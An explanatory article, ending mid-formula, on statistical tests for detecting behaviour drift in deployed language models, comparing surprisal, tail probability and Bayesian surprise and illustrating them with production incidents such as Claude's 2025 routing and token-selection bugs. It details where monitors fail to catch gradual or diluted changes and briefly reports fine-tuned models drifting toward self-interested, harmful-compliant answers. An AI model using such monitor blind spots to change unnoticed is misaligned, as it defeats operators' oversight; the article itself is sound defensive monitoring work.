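# Detecting drift in deployed model behaviour: single-observation surprise tests and streak tests

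## What a monitor watches and what counts as drift

Drift detection means comparing a deployed AI model's behaviour over weeks or months with what its operators expect, and deciding when the difference is larger than chance would explain. A language model that passed its tests at release may behave differently later because its provider updates it under the same name, a software fault garbles its output, or new users ask harder questions. The statistical methods come from quality control, where engineers have used rules to spot faulty production processes for decades.

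Two of the simplest rules for detecting drift are the single-observation surprise test and the streak test. A surprise test raises an alarm as soon as one observation is very improbable under the monitor's prediction. A streak test raises an alarm once a set number of consecutive observations have each been mildly unusual, or have all fallen on the same side of the predicted median. Which works better depends on what the monitor watches and how the behaviour goes wrong.

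### From behaviour to a sequence of numbers

A monitor works on scores that someone has to choose. For a coding assistant, the score might be whether the code passes its tests. For a chatbot, it might be whether the reply is a refusal, or a grade from one to seven given by a second language model, called the judge model. For an agent, which is a model that acts through software tools, the operator might log the category of each tool call, such as a file read or a web search. The operator can also count any of these daily. An observation is one scored unit, which can be a single reply, a task run or a batch of them counted together.

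In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) treats each completed interaction as a prompt, a response and any feedback that followed from the user or a tool. A scoring function reduces the interaction to a number Zₜ, and the monitor watches the sequence Z₁, Z₂, Z₃ and so on. No score suits every purpose, and the monitor can't detect drift that doesn't change the chosen score. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained two small open models further on harmful medical advice and found a clear shift towards self-interested answers and compliance with harmful requests. An overall score across all the test questions would have missed this shift, because it was in particular dimensions.

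"Expected behaviour" has an equally concrete meaning. The operator picks a baseline, a period or sample of behaviour accepted as normal, and derives from it a predictive distribution: the probabilities the monitor assigns to the next observation before seeing it. Suppose a model refused 200 of 10,000 baseline requests, or 2%. For the next batch of 500 the monitor then predicts about 10 refusals, with a chance of roughly 96% that the count lands between 4 and 16. A count of 12 is unremarkable, while 25 is very hard to square with the baseline. (There are several ways to measure that surprise, and they can disagree.)

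All of this assumes that behaviour is stable during the reference period. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a decline that began at the first turn of a conversation, before any reference period, so the streams meant to define normal behaviour were already getting worse. In one replay, with thresholds set for a 5% chance of a false alarm, the best configuration of any detector raised an alarm after the change in only 6.7% of cases, and false alarms alone could account for most of those.

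### Why a score moves

An obvious possible cause of drift is a change in the model's weights or the software around them. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford AI governance group AIGI, describes the usual arrangement, in which developers freeze the weights before release and change them only in discrete updates, so the model learns nothing from its users. The operator may not be told about an update. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) lists silent provider updates as a form of model drift and warns that error-rate monitoring will not catch them. This is plausible, since a worse answer can still arrive without a technical error.

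The requests can change while the system stays the same. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes an experiment with Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, in which the experimenters mixed in more complex prompts from step 200 that the model could not answer correctly. Performance fell although the model had not changed. An alarm is still useful in such a case, but rolling back the software would not restore performance.

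Changes in usage and problems in the system can occur together. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a week in which OpenAI's engineers investigated complaints about Codex, the company's coding agent, and found several small problems but no single large fault. Usage had changed, with more sessions relying on compaction, where the model summarises a nearly full conversation and starts again from the summary. Tests confirmed that performance falls as the number of compactions increases. There were also problems in the system itself. The model did slightly worse on some older hardware, and a bug in token selection, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, made it switch languages mid-sentence.

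The scorer can also change. Kaplan argues that a judge model's biases cancel as long as they are the same before and after the change under study. If the judge's provider updates it in between, the biases may not cancel.

Apparent drift can also come from chance, because models answer differently each time. Kaplan asks how to interpret a misalignment rate that rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. In two samples of 1,000 replies, that is a rise from 4 misaligned replies to 9. If the true rate stayed the same, the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of about 3.6, so a gap of 5 is not unusual. Kaplan's remedy is a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model to measure how much apparent drift is noise. The closest earlier figures Kaplan found come from Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who compared 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported that the same version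 gave a different answer when asked again 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

### One odd reply, a shift, a slide

Drift means a lasting change in the distribution of the scored behaviour. A single bizarre reply may deserve attention, particularly if it is dangerous, but it counts as drift only if such replies have become more or less likely.

In the textbook case, drift is a sudden shift. The change-point formulation that Xie applies to language models has scores follow a distribution F₀ until an unknown time κ and a different distribution F₁ afterwards. Xie adds that real streams need a looser formulation, because users adapt to earlier replies and tools feed results back into later prompts. In that version, the change is in the distribution of each score given what came before it, and behaviour may keep changing after κ.

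Gradual drift is harder to date. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes models that began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. One "little goblin" in an answer was harmless, but use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company did not find this especially alarming at the time, and a bigger rise came with GPT-5.4 some months later. The main source was a training reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. Use of the word rose in steps, one with each release, and looks gradual only over a longer period. Smoother drift would be more likely if models learned from their users. Oxford AIGI imagines a coding assistant that updates itself on whatever satisfies people and learns that those who protest against a refusal usually have honest reasons. It would refuse less and less often over thousands of conversations, with no update or attack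 to mark when the change happened.

Goblin mentions were also concentrated in the Nerdy personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions. Its rate of mentions was about 78 times that of all other responses. Counting across all traffic dilutes a change like this, and the same dilution hid a more serious fault at another company.

### The Claude faults of August and September 2025

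Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes several weeks of worse answers for some users of its Claude models to three overlapping infrastructure bugs. The first began on 5 August, when a routing error sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, its follow-ups tended to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's Bedrock platform, the misrouted share never passed 0.18%.

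The second bug, a misconfiguration on servers that use Google's TPU chips, began on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the context, so the answer to an English question might include Thai characters. It affected Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The third bug came from new token-selection code, dated 25 August in one part of the postmortem and 26 August in another. That code exposed a compiler fault that could drop the most probable token, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed that this bug affected Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it also affected some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 traffic.

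Engineers rolled back the second bug on 2 September. On 4 September they deployed a routing fix and rolled back the third bug for Haiku 3.5. They rolled it back for Opus 3 on 12 September, the same day the company's status page, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), first listed that model as affected by the second issue reported there. Outsiders had little information in the meantime. On 9 September, Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, could quote only "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests.

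Anthropic had benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, and trial releases to small groups. It writes that these checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final results looked sound. The evaluations were also noisy, privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read, and the symptoms differed between platforms. Users noticed in early August, but their first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal feedback. The growing frequency and persistence of the complaints led the company to open an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first bug. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but no one immediately connected the jump to that day's load-balancing change.

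An invented example shows how hard a partial fault can be to detect. In it, 5% of healthy replies and half of misrouted replies fail a check, and the operator scores 1,000 replies a day. A fault that misroutes a share f of the traffic raises the failure rate by f × 45 percentage points. At 0.8% of traffic, the rise is 0.36 points, about half the standard deviation of the daily figure, so no single day would look unusual. The operator would have to average about 33 days of data for the rise to reach three standard deviations of that average, and the real bug ran at its initial level for only 24 days. At 16% of traffic, the rise is 7.2 points, more than ten standard deviations of the daily figure, and one day of data would be enough to detect it.

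Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on production systems, but a similar episode followed within months. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), published on 23 April, traces the new complaints to three changes in the software around the model. On 4 March, the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays. On 26 March, it shipped a change to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which hurt coding quality. The company undid these changes on 7, 10 and 20 April respectively.

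None of these changes affected the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model, so a monitor there would have found nothing. Each change affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule. Anthropic says the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, which its internal evaluations did not at first reproduce. Several weeks of testing had shown no regression from the brevity instruction, and the problem appeared only when the investigation ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. The lowered reasoning effort was deliberate, but it still counts as drift if users' results got worse and stayed worse, because drift is defined by behaviour, regardless of intent.

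### False alarms and delay

A flag marks a single observation whose surprise exceeds a set level. An alarm is the monitor's signal to an engineer that behaviour has departed from expectation. Every flag raises an alarm under the single-observation test, whereas a streak test requires a long enough run of flags. Xie defines the alarm time τ as the first time t at which a statistic Wₜ, computed from the scores so far, exceeds a threshold b. Both tests fit this definition, with Wₜ being the surprise of the latest observation in the single-observation test and the length of the current run of flags in the streak test.

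Two numbers describe how well such a rule works. The mean time to false alarm is the average number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed; quality engineers call it the in-control average run length. The detection delay is the number of observations between the start of drift and the alarm. Either is easy to optimize if you ignore the other, since never alarming avoids all false alarms and alarming at every observation removes almost all delay.

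*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) shows that standard tools can raise false alarms or miss drift. Singh ran five common detectors on census records (no language models) over 30 simulated days, with five repetitions. When nothing had changed, the Population Stability Index, which compares histograms, alarmed on all 30 days with daily batches of 50 records. With 200 records, it alarmed on 1.6 days in 30, or about once in 19 days. Maximum Mean Discrepancy, which measures the distance between two samples, gave hardly any false alarms but detected almost none of the drift. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares cumulative distributions, had the best balance, with one false alarm in 150 simulated days at 200 records per batch and detection on up to 90% of drift days. One false alarm is too few to estimate the mean time between false alarms, but the contrast with the other two detectors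 is clear.

False alarms take time to check, and engineers who get too many begin to ignore the monitor or switch it off, which Singh calls alarm fatigue. Even a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 observations means ten a day for an operator who scores 10,000 replies daily. Some designs control the chance of any false alarm up to a given time instead of the average wait before one. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* caps that chance at 15% in its language-model trial.

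A monitor's design can also delay its alarms. One detector in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* averaged over 20 turns and then discarded its first 20 averages, so it could not alarm before turn 40, although the first scheduled change came at turn 34. To compare two rules fairly, an operator needs to set their thresholds so that both have the same mean time to false alarm, then measure which has the shorter delay for the kind of drift the operator fears.

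## How surprising an observation is: three measures that differ

Both tests need a number for how badly an observation fits the prediction. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) collects 18 such measures from research on the brain and learning. Three of them cover most of what someone monitoring a model might want: surprisal, tail probability and Bayesian surprise. These mostly give similar results for ordinary behaviour, but an observation can be extreme by one measure and unremarkable by another.

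### The prediction

Write θ for the unknown quantity behind the behaviour, such as a model's true refusal rate, and π(θ) for the monitor's belief, meaning the probabilities it gives to the possible values of θ after the baseline. If the operator knew θ, the probability of the next observation y would be p(y | θ). Since nobody knows θ, the monitor averages over its belief:

p(y | baseline) = ∫ p(y | θ) π(θ) dθ

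This average is the posterior predictive distribution. For counts of refusals or failures, the integral has an exact solution. Suppose that every refusal rate from 0 to 1 was equally plausible before the baseline, which statisticians write as Beta(1, 1). The Beta distributions are a family of curves over that range with two parameters, a and b, that behave like running counts of refusals and non-refusals. After r refusals in n requests, the belief is Beta(a, b) with a = 1 + r and b = 1 + n − r. The probability of k refusals in the next m requests is then

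P(k) = C(m, k) × B(a + k, b + m − k) / B(a, b)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests out of m, and B is the Beta function, the constant that makes each curve in the family enclose an area of 1. This is the Beta-binomial distribution. It assumes that every request has the same chance of a refusal, independently of the others.

The formula widens the prediction when the baseline is small. Its variance is the ordinary binomial variance multiplied by (a + b + m)/(a + b + 1). For the earlier example, with 200 refusals in 10,000 baseline requests and a new batch of 500, that factor is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 3.2 refusals. With a baseline of only 10 refusals in 500 requests, the observed rate is still 2%, but the factor is almost 2 and the standard deviation rises to 4.6. It is larger because, with so few baseline requests, the true rate could easily be 3%.

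### Three numbers for one observation

Surprisal is −ln p(y), the negative natural logarithm of the predicted probability of the observed outcome y. An outcome with a predicted probability of one half has a surprisal of 0.7 nats, and one with a predicted probability of 1 in 1,000 has a surprisal of 6.9 nats. If the outcome is continuous, a probability density replaces the probability, and surprisal then depends on the units. Measuring response times in milliseconds instead of seconds adds 6.9 nats to every surprisal, so only differences between surprisals are meaningful.

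Tail probability is the predicted probability of an observation at least as extreme as the one seen. "Extreme" can be defined in several ways, and *Anomaly detection using surprisals* (Hyndman and Frazier, 2026) defines it as improbable. If S is the surprisal of a random draw from the prediction and s is the surprisal observed, the tail probability is Pr(S ≥ s). For a normal distribution, this equals the p-value of a two-sided z-test, but the two differ when the distribution has two peaks. If a judge model gives almost every reply a 1, 2, 6 or 7, a grade of 4 is very rare but close to the average, so a test based on distance from the average would miss it. This definition can also flag counts that are unusually low as well as unusually high. A monitor that only computes the probability of "at least this many refusals" would give a batch with no refusals a tail probability of 1, although a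 model that has stopped refusing is probably more worrying than one that refuses too often.

Bayesian surprise measures how far the observation moves the belief about θ. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, define it as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the belief after the observation from the belief before it:

∫ π(θ | y) ln [π(θ | y) / π(θ)] dθ

Bayesian surprise is zero if the belief stays the same. With logarithms to base 2, its unit is called a "wow", which is 0.69 nats. *Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016) measures the divergence from the earlier belief to the later one, rather than from the later to the earlier, which gives somewhat different values. Surprisal depends on the belief only through one predicted probability, as Modirshanechi and colleagues point out, whereas Bayesian surprise needs the whole distribution over θ.

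For the refusal example, the formulas give these values for a new batch of 500 requests:

| Baseline | Refusals in new batch | Surprisal (nats) | Tail probability | Bayesian surprise (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 in 10,000 | 12 | 2.4 | 53% | 0.01 |
| 200 in 10,000 | 0 | 9.9 | 0.012% | 0.24 |
| 200 in 10,000 | 25 | 10.1 | 0.007% | 0.50 |
| 10 in 500 | 25 | 6.0 | 0.8% | 1.9 |

The last two rows have the same new batch and the same baseline rate, but the measures rank them in opposite orders. The 25 refusals are far more improbable with the large baseline, but they change the belief almost four times as much with the small one, because that belief was based on less evidence.

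### Rare but unremarkable

Surprisal alone can be misleading. Any number drawn at random from 1 to 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a surprisal of 6.9 nats, yet no result should surprise us. Warren Weaver made this point in 1948 and proposed an index to deal with it, which *A surprising result about surprise index* (Cook, 2024) explains. The index takes the average probability of an outcome drawn from the distribution, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible outcomes, and divides it by the probability of the outcome that occurred. For equally likely outcomes it is always 1, however many there are. In the refusal example with the large baseline, it is 0.93 for a count of 12 and about 2,150 for a count of 25. Weaver could not find a formula for the sum in the binomial or Poisson case, but a computer can add up the 501 terms in this example.

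Tail probability also handles the random draw correctly. All 1,000 outcomes are at least as improbable as the one drawn, so the tail probability is 1.

Long replies from a language model raise the same problem. If a reply has 500 tokens (word fragments) with an average surprisal of 1 nat each, its total surprisal is 500 nats and its probability is about 1 in 10²¹⁷. Almost every other reply of that length is about as improbable. A monitor therefore has to compare the reply's surprisal with the surprisals of normal replies to similar prompts. Similarly, when Hyndman and Frazier don't trust their model's exact probabilities, they estimate the tail probability as the share of observed surprisals that are at least as large. This works if the model ranks the most improbable observations in the right order.

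A reply's total surprisal can hide a local fault. One of the Claude bugs of August 2025 put Thai characters into answers to English questions. Suppose such a character adds 15 nats when a healthy copy of the model scores the text. If token surprisals vary independently with a standard deviation of 1.5 nats, the total for 500 tokens has a standard deviation of about 34 nats, so an extra 15 would not stand out. The operator would be more likely to catch the fault by checking the largest surprisal of any single token. A reply that repeats one phrase over and over needs a separate check. It is very predictable, so its surprisal is low and its tail probability is close to 1, and a monitor that flags only high surprisals would miss it.

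Another correction compares the outcome with the most probable one. Lecture slides from CBMS-MUM (2012) call the ratio of their densities "relative predictive surprise" and trace it to a 1985 book by the statistician James Berger. Its negative logarithm is the "residual information surprise" that Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Mutual Information Surprise*. They object that finding the most probable outcome requires an all-knowing oracle. That objection seems too strong for counts, because the monitor's own prediction gives the most probable count, but it is fair for text, which has far too many possible replies to search.

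The ratio alone would not be enough to measure surprise. If one outcome has a probability of 1% and 990 others have 0.1% each, each of the 990 is a tenth as likely as the most likely outcome, yet one of them occurs 99% of the time. The tail probability for any of them is 99%, which is sensible because seeing one of them is unsurprising.

Tail probability also has a weakness, because it ranks outcomes by probability but ignores how much their probabilities differ. If the probabilities of the same 1,000 outcomes fall gradually from 0.00101 for the first to 0.00099 for the last, the last outcome has a tail probability of about 0.1%, although it is almost as likely as the others. A monitor that flags this outcome keeps to its stated false-alarm rate, but the engineer learns nothing from the flag about what went wrong.

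### What a well-informed monitor overlooks

A rare observation can have little or no Bayesian surprise. Itti and Baldi give the example of data that are very improbable, and equally so, under the only two hypotheses being considered. The data are a strong outlier but don't favour either hypothesis, so the Bayesian surprise is zero. Their other example is a screen of randomly coloured pixels. Every frame is improbable, but a viewer soon learns that the screen shows noise, and further frames don't change that belief. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* calls this the snow-screen paradox.

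The evidence that people react to Bayesian surprise is mixed. Itti and Baldi tracked the eyes of eight people watching video clips, and Bayesian surprise predicted where they looked nearly 20% better than the next best of the six measures tried. In *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences*, surprisal and Bayesian surprise rose and fell almost together, but Bayesian surprise was much worse at predicting how unpredictable listeners found the sounds. Neither result shows which measure is better for detecting drift.

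The main problem with using Bayesian surprise as an alarm is that a belief based on a lot of data hardly changes. Wang and colleagues call such a belief "stubborn" and cite the discovery of the J particle, which lived unusually long for its class. One observation would barely have shifted physicists' beliefs about particle lifetimes in general, so its Bayesian surprise would have been small.

For a normally distributed score with a known standard deviation, the Bayesian surprise of an observation z standard deviations from the mean of n baseline observations is roughly z²/2n. For an observation six standard deviations out, the exact value is 1.5 nats after 10 baseline observations and 0.0018 nats after 10,000. The tail probability remains tiny, at about 1 in 100 million and 1 in 500 million respectively. Bayesian surprise therefore becomes less suitable for catching a single glaring anomaly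 as the baseline grows.

Two existing corrections compare the current belief with a beginner's. One of them, confidence-corrected surprise, is the divergence between the current belief and the one that a beginner with no prior knowledge would form from the latest observation alone. *Balancing New Against Old Information* shows that it increases with both surprisal and Bayesian surprise, so it can stay large when an observation is improbable under a settled belief.

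Bayes factor surprise, R, is the probability of the observation under the beginner's belief divided by its probability under the current belief. Modirshanechi and colleagues show how to convert R into the probability that behaviour has just changed, which is cR/(1 − c + cR), where c is the chance of a change before each observation. A beginner who finds every refusal rate equally plausible gives each refusal count from 0 to 500 a probability of 1/501. For 25 refusals, R is then 49 with the large baseline and 0.8 with the small one. If c is 1%, the probabilities of a change are 33% and 0.8% respectively.

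These figures depend heavily on what the beginner believes. If the operator rules out refusal rates above 10%, which seems reasonable, R rises tenfold and the 33% becomes 83%. Wang and colleagues complain that choosing the prior is difficult and subjective in both repairs.

Their own proposal, mutual information surprise, replaces the question. Mutual information, I(x; y), is the amount by which knowing the input x reduces the uncertainty about the output y. The new measure estimates it from the first n observations, estimates it again after m more, and takes the difference. If the true mutual information has not changed, the difference should, with probability at least 1 − ρ, lie within

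ln((n + m)/n) ± √(2m ln(2/ρ)) × ln(n + m)/(n + m)

With 100 old observations, 20 new ones and ρ = 0.1, the limits are −0.25 and 0.62 nats. A value below the lower limit suggests more noise, a changed process or repetitive sampling, while one above the upper limit suggests less noise, new kinds of output or very aggressive exploration.

Wang and colleagues tested the measure in six simulations in which the output was the remainder when x is divided by 10, with noise or other changes in some of them. The measure stayed within its limits in the simulation of ordinary exploration and left them in the expected direction in the other five, while surprisal and Bayesian surprise varied without a clear pattern. The proof of the limits assumes far fewer observations than possible outputs. These simulations had 100 initial observations and 10 or 20 possible outputs, so the proof does not strictly apply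 to them, although Wang and colleagues adjusted for the resulting bias.

They also simulated mapping pollution with moving sensors, where their method had lower errors than a rule that discards old data once the summed surprisal passes 2.3 nats. That rule is a weak comparison because it has Weaver's problem. In the refusal example with the large baseline, even the most probable count has a surprisal of 2.1 nats, so two ordinary batches would trigger the rule.

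Mutual information surprise does not solve the J-particle problem either. Its limits don't exist for m = 1, and Wang and colleagues argue that nobody can tell from one observation whether it is informative or a mistake. The measure also fits drift detection poorly, because they count a system as "well regulated" if its mutual information is constant, even when its behaviour changes. A model that began refusing exactly the requests it used to answer, and answering those it used to refuse, would meet that definition. In practice the estimate would fall while the two patterns mixed, because it pools old and new data. For a test on single observations, tail probability remains the most practical of these measures, as long as its stated values are right.

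### Using the same data twice

Whether a measure of surprise is right depends on which data went into the prediction. Statisticians worked on this problem while looking for ways to check Bayesian models. In 1980 George Box proposed that analysts compare their data with what the model predicted before seeing any. That check fails when the initial belief is deliberately vague, because the model then predicts almost anything. In 1984 Donald Rubin described the posterior version, in which the analyst fits the model, simulates new data sets from it and checks how often they are at least as extreme as the real one. Andrew Gelman, Xiao-Li Meng and Hal Stern extended this in 1996 to measures of misfit that depend on the unknown parameters as well as the data.

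These checks use the same data to fit the model and to test it. Suppose the operator fits the refusal rate to the 200 refusals in 10,000 and then asks whether 200 is a surprising total. The model predicts about 200, so the tail probability for "at least this many" is about one half. If the baseline had contained 900 refusals, the model would have predicted about 900 and the tail probability would again be about one half, so the check passes whatever the total is.

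Most checks do better than this, but Gelman explains that posterior predictive tail probabilities usually bunch around one half even when the model is correct. Calibrated ones would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. *P Values for Composite Null Models* (Bayarri and Berger, 2000) proposes two replacements, the conditional predictive p-value and the partial posterior predictive p-value. The partial version removes the test statistic's information from the fit before making the prediction. Gelman also reports the defence that the posterior predictive p-value is a valid posterior probability whether or not its values are spread evenly. That defence is reasonable for someone who wants to know if a model could have produced data like these, but it doesn't help an operator who needs 1% of healthy observations to have tail probabilities below 1%.

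A monitor can avoid the problem by predicting each observation only from earlier ones. In the normal example, suppose the standard deviation σ is known and the monitor estimates the mean from n observations. It predicts the next observation with a variance of σ²(1 + 1/n), which allows for the error in the estimated mean. New observations vary around the estimated mean with exactly this variance, but each of the n old observations has a variance of only σ²(1 − 1/n) around it, because it helped determine that mean. With n = 10, a test at the 5% level flags 5% of new observations but only 3% of old ones. With n = 10,000, the gap nearly disappears for single observations, but the test of the total remains useless.

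This follows from a general result called the probability integral transform. Let F(y) be the predicted probability of a value no greater than y. If the prediction is correct and continuous, F(Y) is uniform between 0 and 1. This is because, for any u between 0 and 1, F(Y) is at most u exactly when Y is at or below the predicted u-quantile, which happens with probability u. The same argument applied to surprisals shows that tail probabilities are also uniform, so 1% of them fall below 1%. If each prediction is correct given all earlier observations, the transformed values are also independent. Each observation then has an even chance of falling on either side of its predicted median, independently of the others, and the streak test relies on this.

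Counts are discrete, so the result holds only approximately for them. With the large refusal baseline, the counts with tail probabilities below 1% are 0 to 2 and 20 or more. Their total probability is 0.71%, so a nominal 1% test gives false alarms less than 1% of the time and loses a little sensitivity. An operator can restore exact uniformity by adding a random fraction of the observed count's probability to the probability of all lower counts, but two monitors with identical data may then give different results for a borderline batch.

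## Raising an alarm on one surprising observation

The single-observation test has one setting, a level α. The monitor computes the tail probability of each new observation and raises an alarm if that probability is below α. It tests each observation separately, so a week of slightly odd observations raises no alarm unless at least one of them has a tail probability below α.

An operator can instead set the alarm level on surprisal. While the prediction stays the same, the two rules are equivalent, because the tail probability falls as surprisal rises and every surprisal level has a matching α. They differ when the spread of the prediction changes. For a roughly normal count with standard deviation σ, an observation z standard deviations from the mean has a surprisal of about z²/2 + ln σ + 0.92 nats. If σ is 2.2, an alarm level of 7.5 nats is 3.4 standard deviations from the mean, and 0.07%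 of healthy observations exceed it. If σ is 22, the same level is only 2.6 standard deviations from the mean, and 0.8% exceed it. A hundredfold growth in traffic could widen the daily count that much, giving the operator about twelve times as many false alarms at the same setting. Setting the level on the tail probability avoids this increase.

### The wait for a false alarm

Suppose nothing has changed, and each observation raises an alarm with probability α, independently of the others. Call the mean time to false alarm E. The first observation always takes one step. With probability 1 − α it raises no alarm and the wait starts again from the beginning, so

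E = 1 + (1 − α)E, which gives E = 1/α

By the same reasoning, the mean detection delay is 1/β, where β is the chance of an alarm at each observation after the drift begins.

Individual waits for a false alarm vary a lot around these means. With α at 0.1%, the mean wait is 1,000 observations, but half of all waits end within 693 and one in ten ends within about 105. An early false alarm is therefore weak evidence that the level is wrong.

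The classical case is the control chart, which Walter Shewhart introduced at Bell Labs in 1924. An engineer plots each measurement against the baseline mean and investigates any point more than three standard deviations from it. For normally distributed data, α is then 0.27% and the mean time to false alarm is 370 observations. Notes from Auburn University explain that the rate has to be low because false alarms disrupt a factory and cost a lot. If the data are not normally distributed, up to one observation in nine can fall outside the limits. Shewhart knew this and defended his limits on the grounds that they worked in practice.

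Three-sigma limits detect large changes quickly and small ones slowly. If the mean shifts by three standard deviations, half of all observations fall outside the limits, so detection takes two observations on average. Detecting a shift of two standard deviations takes 6.3 observations on average, and detecting a shift of one takes 44.

Three-sigma limits suit a factory that takes a few dozen measurements a day. An operator who scores 10,000 replies a day and wants only one false alarm in 100 days needs an α of one in a million, and few predictions are accurate that far into the tail.

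Watching more scores also makes false alarms more frequent. The Claude faults of 2025 affected different platforms and models at different times, which is a good reason to monitor each slice of traffic separately. But with 20 independent slices, each with an α of 0.27%, the chance of at least one false alarm in a round is 5.3%, or about one round in 19. *Bayesian Deep Count Regression and Anomaly Detection* (Huang, Chen and Scott, 2026) has the same problem with 1,120 series, one for each combination of region, country and type of event. It predicts weekly counts of reported political events, such as threats and assaults, and scores unusual weeks by the predicted probability of a count that high. Even if every prediction were calibrated, a level of 0.1% would flag about one healthy series a week.

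### Why pass/fail scores defeat the test

Many scores for AI models have only two values, such as whether code passes or fails its tests. If the predicted failure rate is 2%, every failure has a surprisal of 3.9 nats and every pass has 0.02 nats. An alarm level between those values raises an alarm on every failure, which means a false alarm every 50 replies on average. A level above 3.9 never raises one. The operator can't choose a false alarm rate between these two, and using tail probability instead doesn't help, since it also has only two values.

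The operator could make alarms rarer by ignoring most failures at random, but this would make true alarms rarer in the same proportion. If the failure rate triples to 6%, alarms come three times as often, whatever fraction of failures the operator ignores. To get one false alarm per 2,000 days at 200 replies a day, the operator would have to ignore all but one failure in 8,000. After the rate tripled, the monitor would then take almost two years, on average, to raise an alarm.

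### Counting failures by the day

The remedy is to count failures over a batch of replies and treat the count as one observation. Suppose 20 of 1,000 baseline replies failed and the operator scores 200 replies a day. With a uniform prior, the posterior for the failure rate is Beta(21, 981), and the number of failures a day follows a beta-binomial distribution with a mean of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 2.2.

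The predicted probability is 0.13% for a count of 13 or more and 0.05% for a count of 14 or more. An operator who wants a tail probability below 0.1% therefore sets the alarm at 14. The table compares this cut-off with two lower ones. The last three columns give the daily chance of an alarm if the true failure rate is 2%, 3% or 6%, assuming that replies fail independently.

| Alarm at | Predicted tail probability | True rate 2% | True rate 3% | True rate 6% |
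|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1.8% | 0.75% | 8.1% | 77% |
| 12 or more | 0.33% | 0.08% | 1.8% | 54% |
| 14 or more | 0.05% | 0.006% | 0.31% | 32% |

With the cut-off at 14, the monitor detects a rise to 6% after about three days on average. A rise to 3% takes 322 days to detect, so in practice the monitor misses it, even though users would see 50% more failures. Lowering the cut-off to 10 reduces that delay to 12 days, but a healthy model with a 2% failure rate would then cause a false alarm about every 134 days. That may be acceptable if an investigation takes an hour. Rules that combine results from several days can do better on small changes, and the streak test is the simplest of these rules.

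The predicted tail probability is higher than the false-alarm rate in the 2% column because a prediction from only 1,000 baseline replies allows for a higher true rate.

Shewhart's limits would fit this example badly. Three standard deviations above the mean is 10.8 failures, so the alarm would sound at 11 or more, which has a predicted probability of 0.8%. That is six times what the normal distribution gives for one side, because small counts have a longer upper tail. The lower limit would be below zero, and no exact rule at the 0.1% level could detect an improvement either, because a day without failures has a probability of 2.1%. The operator would need almost 400 replies in a batch to bring the probability of a zero count down to 0.1%. This limitation matters for refusals, where a drop to zero is the greater worry.

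With daily batches, the monitor can raise the alarm as soon as the running count reaches 14, without waiting for the day to end. This leaves the false-alarm rate unchanged because the count never falls during the day, so the same days trigger an alarm either way. If a fault made half of all replies fail, the count would reach 14 after about 28 replies, or roughly three and a half hours into the day if traffic is even.

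### Surprise as a reason to look closer

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, use surprisal as part of a larger system that tries to estimate which part of a deployed AI system is causing risk and then adjust it. In their worked example, an assistant answers a clinician's questions about combining medicines. During the baseline it usually answered cautiously, for instance by citing a source or recommending a review. The monitor assigns a probability of 0.96 to cautious answers and 0.04 to confident, uncited answers that recommend no review. A confident answer of this kind has a surprisal of −ln 0.04, or 3.219 nats, which exceeds the threshold of 2.50, so the system flags it for investigation.

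This test is equivalent to a pass/fail score. Cautious answers have a surprisal of 0.04 nats and confident ones 3.219, so any threshold between those values would flag the same answers, and a healthy assistant would trigger a flag on average once every 25 answers. The threshold of 2.50 would matter only if the prediction changed. Since e^−2.5 is 0.082, the monitor would stop flagging confident answers once it had learned to expect them more than 8.2% of the time, so an assistant that slowly became careless could stop triggering flags.

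Banerjee and Raju don't treat the flag as an alarm, which makes the high rate of flags more tolerable. They argue that a surprising answer is not necessarily a risky one, and that an expected answer can be dangerous. The system estimates the risk from data, hardware and model after every interaction, flagged or not. In the example, it rates the data risk at 0.977, above the limit of 0.3, so it switches off a poorly sourced reference and requires two approved sources to agree before it permits a confident answer. Banerjee and Raju assumed the estimates behind that rating, and they acknowledge that they have not tested the framework on large systems or benchmarks.

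They do prove a limit on how often surprisal can exceed a threshold τ in the long run, in their Corollary 10:

Pr(surprisal ≥ τ) ≤ (U + H*) / τ

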